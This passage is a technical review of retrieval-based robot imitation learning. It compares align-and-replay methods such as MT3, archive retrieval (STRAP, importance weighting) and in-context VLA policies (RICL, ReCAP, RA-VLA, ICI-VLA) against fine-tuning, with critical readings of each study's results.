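
Each point on those graphs comes from 36 attempts on familiar objects or 24 on new ones. By the rule of thumb applied to Toyota's tests, with 36 attempts per method we can usually detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The ranking of the middle methods is therefore uncertain, but MT3 leads at every data size.

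Part of MT3's improvement with more demonstrations may come from the pose estimator, which was trained on objects rotated by up to 45° either way. If an object is at a random angle, a single demonstration has a 25% chance of being within 45° of it. With three demonstrations at random angles, the chance that at least one is close enough is $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$, and with ten it is 94%.

The split methods improved quickly up to 10 demonstrations and had levelled off by 50, while MT-ACT+ improved fastest between 10 and 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single policy to overtake the others eventually, because retrieval picks one recording and can't combine what several show. It had not done so within the range they tested.

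The other controlled experiment spread a fixed 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. MT-ACT+ did better with more tasks, even though each had fewer demonstrations. It did about as well with 150 demonstrations of 50 tasks as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. A cloned policy can apply some of what it learns from one toaster to another.

MT3 got better with new objects, because the library was more likely to contain something similar, but worse with familiar ones. Its search weighs shape against position, so it may choose a different toaster at the right angle, or the right toaster at an angle that makes the pose hard to estimate.

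### Separating the split from retrieval

BC-BC and MT-ACT+ use the same network and the same recordings, so the difference between them is due to the split. BC-BC generally did better, which shows that the split helps even without retrieval. The tenfold figure compares MT-ACT+ with the average of all four split methods, three of which use retrieval in at least one phase, so the split alone probably contributed less than that.

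The split also has a drawback. Unlike MT-ACT+, BC-BC got worse on familiar objects as the 150 demonstrations covered more tasks. Dreczkowski and colleagues suspect that the alignment policy does not benefit from variety because it learns only from simulated straight-line paths, while the interaction policy has too few real recordings of each object.

Retrieval added a further gain in each phase. The methods with retrieved alignment beat those with cloned alignment on average, and the methods with replayed interaction beat those with cloned interaction. In the alignment phase, however, looking up a recording only supplies the target. The pose estimator and the motion planner handle most of what a cloned policy would have to learn, so much of the gain in that phase comes from geometry and a network trained elsewhere.

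The 2025 experiments don't test retrieval without the split, but the 2023 study does. With one demonstration per object, VINN did poorly, though better than plain behavioural cloning. The split did much better with a cloned interaction, and best with retrieval. With ten demonstrations per object, VINN clearly beat plain cloning. Replay in particular depends on alignment. In *RESET* (2026), a robot that replayed a demonstration without adjusting for moved objects succeeded in 8% of attempts on average.

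### A thousand tasks in 17 hours

For the large test, the team recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours on one robot, or about a minute per task. At that rate, 50 demonstrations per task would have taken 850 hours. Earlier cloned policies used even more demonstrations per task. RT-1, from 2022, learned 744 tasks from about 130,000 demonstrations, or 175 per task.

A "task" is one skill on one object, so folding ten different pairs of shorts counts as ten tasks. The 1,000 tasks cover 534 distinct skills and 402 objects. The largest groups are placing (187 tasks), inserting (112) and picking up (90). Each task consists of a single interaction.

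The team then tested every task twice, along with 100 tasks on new objects of familiar kinds, for 2,200 attempts in all. The lighting varied, with 5 to 20 other objects nearby. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of attempts with the demonstrated objects and 68% with new ones. The standard errors are about one and three points, so these averages are quite precise, but two attempts are too few to estimate the success rate on any single task well.

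The 78% measures how well the robot repeats a task on the same object in a new place. The team rotated objects by at most 45°, which matches the pose estimator's training range and is much less than in the controlled experiments. The test included no other method, so it shows that one library can hold a thousand tasks but not that cloning or fine-tuning would have done worse.

A system that replays single interactions still has to chain them to do a household job. In the team's example of making tea, the robot must pick up a teabag, put it in a mug, pick up the kettle and pour. If each step succeeded 78.25% of the time independently, the robot would complete all four in 37% of attempts.

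Adding a task requires a new recording but no retraining. Each recording takes little storage, and a person can check the estimated alignment on a screen before the arm moves.

### Failures before and during the replay

An expert reviewed the failures on the 1,000 demonstrated tasks, about 435 in all, and assigned causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Pose estimate wrong | 23.9% |
| Unsuitable demonstration retrieved | 22.3% |
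| Object not separated correctly from the scene | 19.5% |
| Remaining failures, mostly with an object in the hand | 29% |

Two thirds of the failures arose before the replay began (the published shares add up to about 95%), so recognising the object and its position was a bigger problem than the replay. The system tends to miss small parts that matter. A kettle's spout is small compared with its body, so the pose estimator sometimes got the kettle's orientation wrong by 180°. The robot also failed to swipe a card because it aligned with the whole cash register, not the slot.

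The failures with an object in the hand come from replaying a fixed motion. If the toast sits a centimetre lower in the gripper than it did in the demonstration, the robot still makes the recorded movement because it cannot detect the error. Tasks that tolerate small deviations, such as wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, succeeded more than 80% of the time. Plugs and small keys, which need millimetre precision, were much harder.

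Some tasks require the robot to respond to what happens on contact, which replay doesn't do. To put a book in a backpack, the robot has to lift the flap with the book, and flaps that look alike move differently if their stiffness differs. Folding cloth and pushing an object step by step to a target also need continual correction. Replay ignores obstacles in its path too, although the study didn't test this. MT3 also can't produce a motion halfway between two recorded ones when a new object requires it.

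*POIL* (2026) similarly criticises such methods for using feedback only to reach the starting pose and then replaying blindly. It also argues that matching whole objects limits them to one category, but the 2023 robot grasped a banana the way it would grasp a bottle, so this limit isn't absolute, at least for simple grasps. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) attributes the difficulty with contact to storing actions as explicit paths relative to the object.

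Nobody appears to have repeated the thousand-task test, but one group has worked on the problem of small parts. In *Task-Critical Part Alignment Improves Imitation of Object Interactions*, Hadjivelichkov, Ægidius and colleagues (2026) modified DINOBot, a 2024 descendant of the Imperial system, to align the hand with the part of the object that the task involves, such as a mug's handle, and to discard inconsistent matches. On seven real tasks with one demonstration each, this raised success by 13.8% overall. The two changes were made together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and mistaken matches became more common with reflective objects. The robot also chained five steps, including pouring wine and cola, in five of ten attempts, close to the 51% expected from the success rates of the single steps.

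The Imperial laboratory has since moved towards policies that adjust their actions as the scene changes. In *SynthICL*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind on three million simulated movements. It takes one demonstration as an input, and it succeeded in 79% of attempts at 16 real tasks it had not been trained on. MT3's 78% is similar, but the tasks differ and the study doesn't include MT3. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) applies a similar idea to wiping, turning and inserting, and reports 78.7% success from one demonstration on objects not seen in training.

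### Retrieval against fine-tuned policies

Align-and-replay has apparently never faced a fine-tuned VLA on the same real-robot demonstrations. Simpler forms of retrieval have, in simulation. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, stored 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 42 for each of 40 tasks. At each step, their program finds 13 similar moments from different demonstrations and combines the action chunks that followed them. They compared it with nine public VLAs that other teams had fine-tuned for LIBERO, first on the standard tasks and then on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, wording or layout. The table shows five of the nine:

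| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| X-VLA, fine-tuned | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| Retrieval, no training | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 82.2% | 27.9% |
| $\pi_0$, fine-tuned | 71.9% | 42.9% |

Retrieval's success rate fell less under the changes than that of any of the nine VLAs, and retrieval beat seven of them on LIBERO-Plus. Some of the VLAs were weak baselines. The $\pi_0$ model in this comparison scored 70.0% on the Spatial suite, where Chand and Villa Floran's fine-tuned version reached 97.7%. Retrieval did worse on the Long suite, at 81.4% against 96.2% for $\pi_{0.5}$. LIBERO's nearly fixed object positions also favour copying. With a tenth of the recordings, about four per task, retrieval still succeeded 77.4% of the time, but Grachev and colleagues did not fine-tune any VLA on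 that smaller set.

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, gave every method a single demonstration of each new task. Sridhar and colleagues' "Retrieve and Play" agent averaged 41.8% on three LIBERO suites. Fine-tuning on the same demonstration gave 41.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 40.7% for GR00T N1.5, although both had first trained on related tasks from the benchmark. The retrieval agent beat $\pi_{0.5}$ by 49.3% to 23.8% when the tasks differed in the object to move, but lost to it by 28.0% to 56.9% when they differed in the layout. On the Meta-World benchmark, the retrieval agent scored 38.1%, between $\pi_{0.5}$ at 25.2% and GR00T at 43.5%.

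Xu and colleagues' own method, TabAct, beat all of these on average, with success rates of 62.7% on LIBERO and 49.3% on Meta-World. It turns each moment of the demonstration into a row of a table, with image features in some columns and the expert's next actions in others. A frozen network, pretrained to fill in missing values in ordinary tables, then predicts the actions for the current moment. With five demonstrations, TabAct's LIBERO average rose to 81.3%. Replacing the network with a nearest-neighbour lookup over the same table lowered success rates on both benchmarks.

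## Adding retrieval to a pretrained robot model

Researchers have combined retrieval with a trained policy in two ways. Some search a large archive for recordings that resemble the new task and train a policy on those together with the new demonstrations, which still takes a training run for every task. Others train a policy once to use examples, then freeze its weights and give it new examples as it acts.

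### Training on recordings from an archive

Du, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Retrieval*, used the new demonstrations both as training data and as a search query. Their archive had no task labels and contained many poor attempts, so training on all of it would have taught the wrong behaviour too. The program looks for archive moments that resemble a moment in the new demonstrations, and the policy trains on both sets by behavioural cloning:

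$$\min_\theta \; -\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\; -\;\frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}$ holds the new demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}$ holds the retrieved moments, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. At that value, if the search adds 100,000 pairs to the 10,000 from the ball and cup, each new pair counts ten times as much as a retrieved one.

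The methods differ mostly in how they measure similarity. Behavior Retrieval compresses each observation and action into a short list of numbers and compares the lists. FlowRetrieval, a 2024 method, compares the motion between image frames, so it can match similar motions that involve different objects.

*STRAP* (Memmel, Berg and colleagues, 2024) retrieves pieces of recordings instead of single moments or whole recordings. The archive may have no recording of a robot putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, but it probably has one of a robot closing a drawer. STRAP cuts each new demonstration wherever the robot's hand nearly stops. It then searches the archive for the stretches that best match each piece, using dynamic time warping, which can match a slow movement with a fast one. The matching uses image features from a pretrained network, so STRAP doesn't need an encoder trained on the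 archive.

Memmel and colleagues also pretrained the same kind of policy on the whole archive and fine-tuned it on the new demonstrations, which makes their study one of the few to compare retrieval directly with fine-tuning. The simulated tests used LIBERO's ten long tasks, with 5 demonstrations each and an archive of 4,500 recordings. The real tests used three kitchens, with 3 demonstrations per kitchen. In these tests, only picking up the object earned half credit. The kitchen columns below show averages over the three kitchens.

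| Method | LIBERO | Kitchens, archive of 150 recordings | Kitchens, archive of about 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on the new demonstrations | 37.9% | 12% | 12% |
| Pretrained on the archive, then fine-tuned | 51.7% | 26% | 20% |
| STRAP | 45.6% | 52% | 55% |

The paper reports that STRAP beat fine-tuning on LIBERO by 6.4 points, but that figure uses the best number of retrieved pieces for each task, which raises STRAP's score to 58.1%. Someone with a new task doesn't know the best number in advance. When STRAP used the same number for every task, fine-tuning scored 6.1 points higher.

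The kitchen results favour STRAP more clearly. Its policy trains on a fixed amount of retrieved data, so a larger archive doesn't dilute the new demonstrations. Fine-tuning got worse when Memmel and colleagues added recordings from DROID, and they found it hard to choose when to stop training. A policy trained on the whole archive and the new demonstrations together fell from 27% to under 1%. But the fine-tuned model was a small policy pretrained on the same archive, not a large VLA, so these results don't show how STRAP would compare with fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$.

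### Why the nearest recordings are not always the best ones

Searching for the nearest moments favours whatever is common in the archive. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 moments of an arm leaving its rest position and 50 of an arm closing a drawer, and all of them closely match moments in the new demonstrations. The search returns all 1,050, so about 95% of the retrieved data shows the arm leaving its rest position.

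Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, correct for this by ranking each archive moment $z$ by a ratio:

$$w(z) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(z)}{p_{\text{archive}}(z)}$$

The numerator estimates how common such moments are in the new demonstrations, and the denominator estimates how common they are in the archive. In the example, the drawer moments now score 20 times as high as the others if both are equally common in the new demonstrations. The estimates also use all the demonstrated moments, not only the nearest, so one odd moment matters less.

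Xie and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy on the data each method retrieved. Square, a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, had 10 demonstrations. The LIBERO column averages five long tasks with 5 demonstrations each, and the real-robot column combines three tasks with 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations.

| Training data | Square | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations only | 1% | 47% | 8/60 |
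| + Behavior Retrieval | 69% | 64% | 13/60 |
| + FlowRetrieval | 79% | 47% | 5/60 |
| + importance-weighted retrieval | 84% | 70% | 34/60 |

The ratio itself seems to matter less than the smoother estimates. Removing the denominator lowered the LIBERO average only from 70.0% to 69.6%, but it lowered success on Square from 84% to 61%. Half of Square's archive shows the nut going onto the wrong peg, so selecting the right data matters more there. Retrieving too much data also hurts. Success on Square was 88% when the method retrieved half of the archive but 54% when it retrieved 60%, which necessarily includes some of the wrong recordings.

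The benefit of retrieval also depends on the encoder's design. Memmel and colleagues found Behavior Retrieval slightly worse than training from scratch on LIBERO (33.4% against 37.9%), while Xie and colleagues found it much better. The two teams averaged over different tasks, and Xie and colleagues redesigned the encoder after the original settings did badly on LIBERO. They didn't compare any method with fine-tuning a pretrained policy.

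Kumar, Dass and colleagues (2025) combine several measures of resemblance in *COLLAGE*. They retrieve separate sets of recordings by appearance, shape and language, train a policy on each set, and give more weight to the sets whose policies best predict the actions in the new demonstrations. They report relative improvements over the best competing method of 11.2% on ten simulated tasks and 57.4% on six real ones.

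### RICL: a policy that takes examples as input

*RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) applies retrieval to a robot policy, following the same group's REGENT, a game-playing agent that acts with retrieved moments in its input. The researchers started from a version of $\pi_0$ that Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned on DROID. VLAs don't normally learn to use examples in their input, so the researchers trained this one further on 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks. At each step, the input also included the four most similar moments from other demonstrations of the same task.

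After this one-off training, a user adds a task by recording 10 to 20 demonstrations for the program to search. The output mixes copied and predicted actions, as REGENT's does. The search takes less than a millisecond, but the longer input makes a rollout about a third slower.

RICL also provides the most direct comparison between retrieval and fine-tuning for a large pretrained policy. Both methods used the same 20 demonstrations of each new task, such as moving a squeegee or putting a bagel in a toaster:

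| Policy | Use of the 20 demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | none | 2.5% |
| RICL | retrieval only | 31.25% |
| Original VLA | fine-tuning | 31.67% |
| RICL | fine-tuning and retrieval | 61.67% |

Retrieval alone therefore did about as well as fine-tuning, and combining them did almost twice as well as either. But the first two figures correspond to 80 attempts, ten on each of eight tasks, while 31.67% and 61.67% fit 60 attempts and not 80. The fine-tuned policies may have faced only six of the tasks, in which case the similar scores for retrieval alone and fine-tuning come from different sets of tasks. On the one task where the team varied the number of demonstrations, moving a plate for steaming rice cakes, fine-tuning the original model beat retrieval alone.

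Fine-tuning RICL beat fine-tuning the original model by 30 points, or about 3.4 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a policy with examples in its context can use its capacity to interpolate between them instead of memorising the task. RICL may also have done better because it had already trained on 400 extra demonstrations from the same robot, which the original model had not. A fairer test would train the original model on those 400 too, without retrieval. Both fine-tuning runs were also short, at 1,000 steps, compared with 6,000 in Cowling's shortened runs for $\pi_{0.5}$.

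With only five demonstrations, RICL began to behave like the original model, and in one attempt it moved the apple on the plate instead of the plate itself. It also fails under large changes in camera position and rarely learns tasks far beyond the original model's abilities.

### ReCAP: correcting a retrieved movement

RICL's users must still steer the robot by remote control to record each new task. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces those recordings with recordings of a body that is easier to record, such as a person's hand. Its method, ReCAP, uses Cosmos Policy, a video-generating network adapted to predict the robot's next actions and the image that should follow them.

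The team trains ReCAP once on paired recordings, in which the robot and the other body do the same tasks. In this training the network learns how the robot's movements must differ from the other body's. The team then freezes the weights, and a user adds a task by putting recordings of the other body into the library. For each attempt, ReCAP works as follows:

1. **Narrow the library.** The program keeps the five recordings whose instruction, object positions and starting arm position are most similar to the present ones.
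2. **Find the moment.** At every control step, it searches those five for the moment $t'$ closest to the present moment $t$:

$$d(t,t') = w_{\text{obj}}\,d_{\text{obj}} + w_{\text{arm}}\,d_{\text{arm}} + w_{\text{img}}\,d_{\text{img}}$$

3. **Retrieve a chunk.** It takes the 16 steps that follow the chosen moment.
4. **Correct it.** The network receives the chunk and the current image and predicts only a correction $\Delta a$:

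$$\hat a = a^{\text{retrieved}} + \Delta a$$

The three distances compare object positions, arm position, and image features, and each $w$ sets how much its distance counts. In the RoboTwin experiments below, arm position has ten times the weight of image features. Suppose a person's hand reached 10 cm forward at a height of 4 cm, but the robot's gripper has to stay 2 cm higher. The retrieved chunk contains the reach, so the network only has to add the 2 cm of height.

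Park and colleagues tested ReCAP on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They trained it on 246 paired recordings of five tasks, with UR5 arms as the other robot, and tested it on five new tasks. They also tested it on PushT, a simple 2D game in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block to a target angle. The robot is a triangular pusher, the recordings come from a round one, and training covers only two of the nine target angles.

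| Method | RoboTwin, new tasks | PushT, new angles |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, no retrieval | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Copying the nearest recording | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| Cosmos Policy, trained on both bodies' recordings | 10.0% | 19.1% |
| ReCAP | 31.5% | 34.9% |

On RoboTwin, copying accounts for 22 of the 27.5 points gained, and the learned correction adds the other 5.5. Judging by the scores, each method probably had 40 attempts per task, or 200 in total, which makes 5.5 points about 1.2 standard errors. But ReCAP led on all five tasks, so the correction probably helps a little. In PushT the correction doubles the success rate, perhaps because the triangle and the disc touch the block so differently that a copied push often turns the block the wrong way.

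Expanding ReCAP's library from 11 tasks to 35 raised its success rate on RoboTwin from 9% to 31.5% without further training. Each expansion added recordings of one of the five test tasks, and success rose each time, so the result mainly shows that ReCAP can use recordings of the task it is performing. The PushT results are better evidence that it can generalise. At each new angle, the policy reached much of its final success rate before the library contained any recordings at that angle. It can evidently combine neighbouring examples, which MT3's replay can't do.

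Predicting the next image helped only in combination with retrieval. In PushT, training ReCAP without next-image prediction lowered its success rate from 34.9% to 27.4%, whereas adding that prediction to a policy without retrieval made it slightly worse. Retrieval also helped an ordinary VLA, raising $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 6.6% to 25.1% at the new angles.

ReCAP's real-robot test trained the policy on 25 paired recordings of a single task, opening a cabinet. It then added ten recordings of a human hand for each of two new tasks, using virtual-reality equipment to track the wrist's position. ReCAP put a bottle in a plastic box in eight of ten attempts and closed the cabinet in three. Without retrieval, the policy mostly repeated the cabinet-opening movement, succeeding once with the bottle and never with the cabinet. The difference on the bottle task is very unlikely to be due to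 chance, but the difference on the cabinet task could easily be.

### What ReCAP saves

Park and colleagues did not fine-tune any policy on the new tasks. Their baseline without retrieval had no information about those tasks beyond the instruction, and the policy trained on both bodies' recordings had no demonstrations of them by the target robot. The study therefore shows that ReCAP beats a model that hasn't adapted, but not that retrieval beats fine-tuning.

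Cosmos Policy succeeded in 32.5% of attempts on the five RoboTwin tasks for which it had the target robot's recordings, about 49 per task, which hints at what fine-tuning might achieve. ReCAP succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on the new tasks, for which it had no recordings from the target robot. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but the similar rates suggest that retrieval may do about as well as training on 50 demonstrations per task. ReCAP reached 43.5% on the tasks it had trained on.

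The case for ReCAP therefore rests mostly on saving compute and data-collection time. The paper states that fine-tuning takes about 24 GPU-hours per task and that hand recordings are about 18 times faster to collect than remote-controlled ones. It cites earlier work for both figures, and the team did not measure either one.

Twenty-four GPU-hours is plausible for fine-tuning a large video model, but the figure doesn't apply to all models. The runs for OpenVLA and for Cowling's $\pi_{0.5}$ took from 10 to 120 GPU-hours. One run can also cover many tasks, as in Chand and Villa Floran's tests with ten tasks at a time. ReCAP itself needs training, which took 20,000 steps on eight GPUs for RoboTwin. If that run took two days, it used 384 GPU-hours, as much as 16 fine-tuning runs of 24 GPU-hours each.

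Recording time can't fall 18-fold for short tasks. Zhao and colleagues needed 36 to 72 seconds per remote-controlled demonstration, including resets. An eighteenth of that is two to four seconds, hardly long enough to put a bottle in a box and take it out again. Even if hand recordings took no time, replacing ten remote-controlled ones would save only 6 to 12 minutes per task. The saving matters more for someone who adds hundreds of tasks or whose tasks are hard to do by remote control.

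### When the policy ignores its examples

A policy can fail to use a good example it is given. *RA-VLA* (Jang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) traces this to ordinary behavioural cloning. During training, the current image is usually enough to predict the expert's action, so cloning does little to teach the network to use the example.

Their method adds a penalty to the training objective. For each training moment, the team computes the prediction error twice, once with a relevant example ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}$) and once with a random one ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}}$):

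$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}})\bigr)$$

The penalty applies unless the relevant example reduces the error by at least the margin $m$, which is 0.01. If the errors are 0.030 and 0.032, the example has reduced the error by only 0.002, and the second term is $0.008\lambda$.

The search was also trained, because an image-based search can confuse picking up a bowl with carrying it when the images look alike. Jang and colleagues used dynamic time warping to find moments with similar actions in different demonstrations, then trained the search to match those moments using only the images and instruction.

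RA-VLA builds on GR00T N1.5. It was trained on three of LIBERO's four suites and tested on the fourth with three demonstrations per task. Averaged over the four choices of test suite, it succeeded in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the model without examples and 20.9% for a version of RICL that used the same improved search. RA-VLA needed both the penalty and the improved search. On the Goal suite, it succeeded in 53.2% of attempts with both, but only 9.8% without the penalty and 10.2% with an ordinary image-based search. On a real arm with four demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 27 of 48 attempts, compared with 17 for RICL and 4 for the model without examples.

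This study has no fine-tuned policy either, but Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned the same GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO. With 25 demonstrations for ten tasks, their model scored 44.8% on Spatial and 46.5% on Object, while RA-VLA scored 32.0% and 55.6% with 30. On Long, the fine-tuned model scored 24.5% with 50 demonstrations and RA-VLA scored 13.0% with 30. Neither method is clearly ahead, since RA-VLA also used about 1,500 demonstrations from the other suites and the fine-tuned models may have stopped training too early.

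### When the policy follows its examples too closely

*ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking failure with what it calls "naive" in-context learning. That version of its policy succeeded 10.7% of the time on RoboTwin, compared with 60.4% for the policy itself. The policy is a vision-language model that writes each action as a string of numbers. It receives three retrieved examples, each a short piece of a recording with its images, instruction and actions.

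These two versions received the same examples, so the 50-point difference doesn't come from better retrieval. The naive version lacked only a training technique called target action masking. A model that outputs numbers one after another is normally trained to predict each number from the correct earlier ones. When its input also contains three similar strings of numbers, it can predict the next number by continuing the pattern, and makes little use of the camera image. On the robot, the earlier numbers are its own predictions, so any mistake affects the later ones. Masking hides some of the earlier numbers during training, which makes copying the pattern less reliable. Yang and colleagues caution that their tests don't prove this explanation.

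Better alignment also matters, but less. As in RA-VLA, the team trained the search to find examples with similar movements. Success fell to 31.4% without the step that ranks examples by movement, and to 38.1% without the step that first filters them by meaning. VLA-0, a policy of the same design that receives no examples, scored 34.6% in its own published tests, so adding examples without masking probably lowered success.

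ReCAP's failures in PushT show a similar problem. Park and colleagues examined 35 failed attempts, and in 25 of them the policy moved the block but never finished the push. At angles far from those in training, the network relied more on the retrieved chunk in failed attempts than in successful ones. Blocking part of the network's access to the chunk made some failed attempts succeed at six of the seven new angles, but it also made many successful attempts fail.

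ICI-VLA provides weaker evidence about new tasks than the other studies. The same task definitions, objects and layouts may appear in both its training data and its tests, although the recordings differ. Its result may therefore mostly show that examples help a policy on tasks it was trained on.

### Searching from the robot's own mistakes

Tests of retrieval often use an expert's recordings as queries, but on a robot the query comes from whatever state the policy has reached. In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) adapted RICL to LIBERO and tested it on 25 tasks. They found that 87.2% of the retrieved moments belonged to the right task when the query came from an expert's recording, but only 51.8% did when it came from the policy's own attempts. Distribution shift therefore affects the search as well as the policy, and a small drift can lead to worse examples,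 which can cause more drift.

The right task label matters less than one might expect, though. The policy turned on a stove in every attempt, even though most of the recordings it retrieved showed someone turning on the stove and putting a pan on it. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing examples, with 250 attempts each. Searching by image features gave 40.0% success, by image features and the arm's position 36.8%, and by the VLA's own features 40.4%. Random examples gave 26.0%. The first three results are too close to rank, but searching by image features and arm position found the most relevant moments in expert recordings and still had the lowest success rate of the three.

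The 26% for random examples may be what the model can do without any. It started from weights already adapted to LIBERO, and Liu and colleagues kept only tasks on which it had succeeded at least once in ten attempts with image retrieval. They didn't test it without examples or fine-tune it on the 20 demonstrations per task that it searched.
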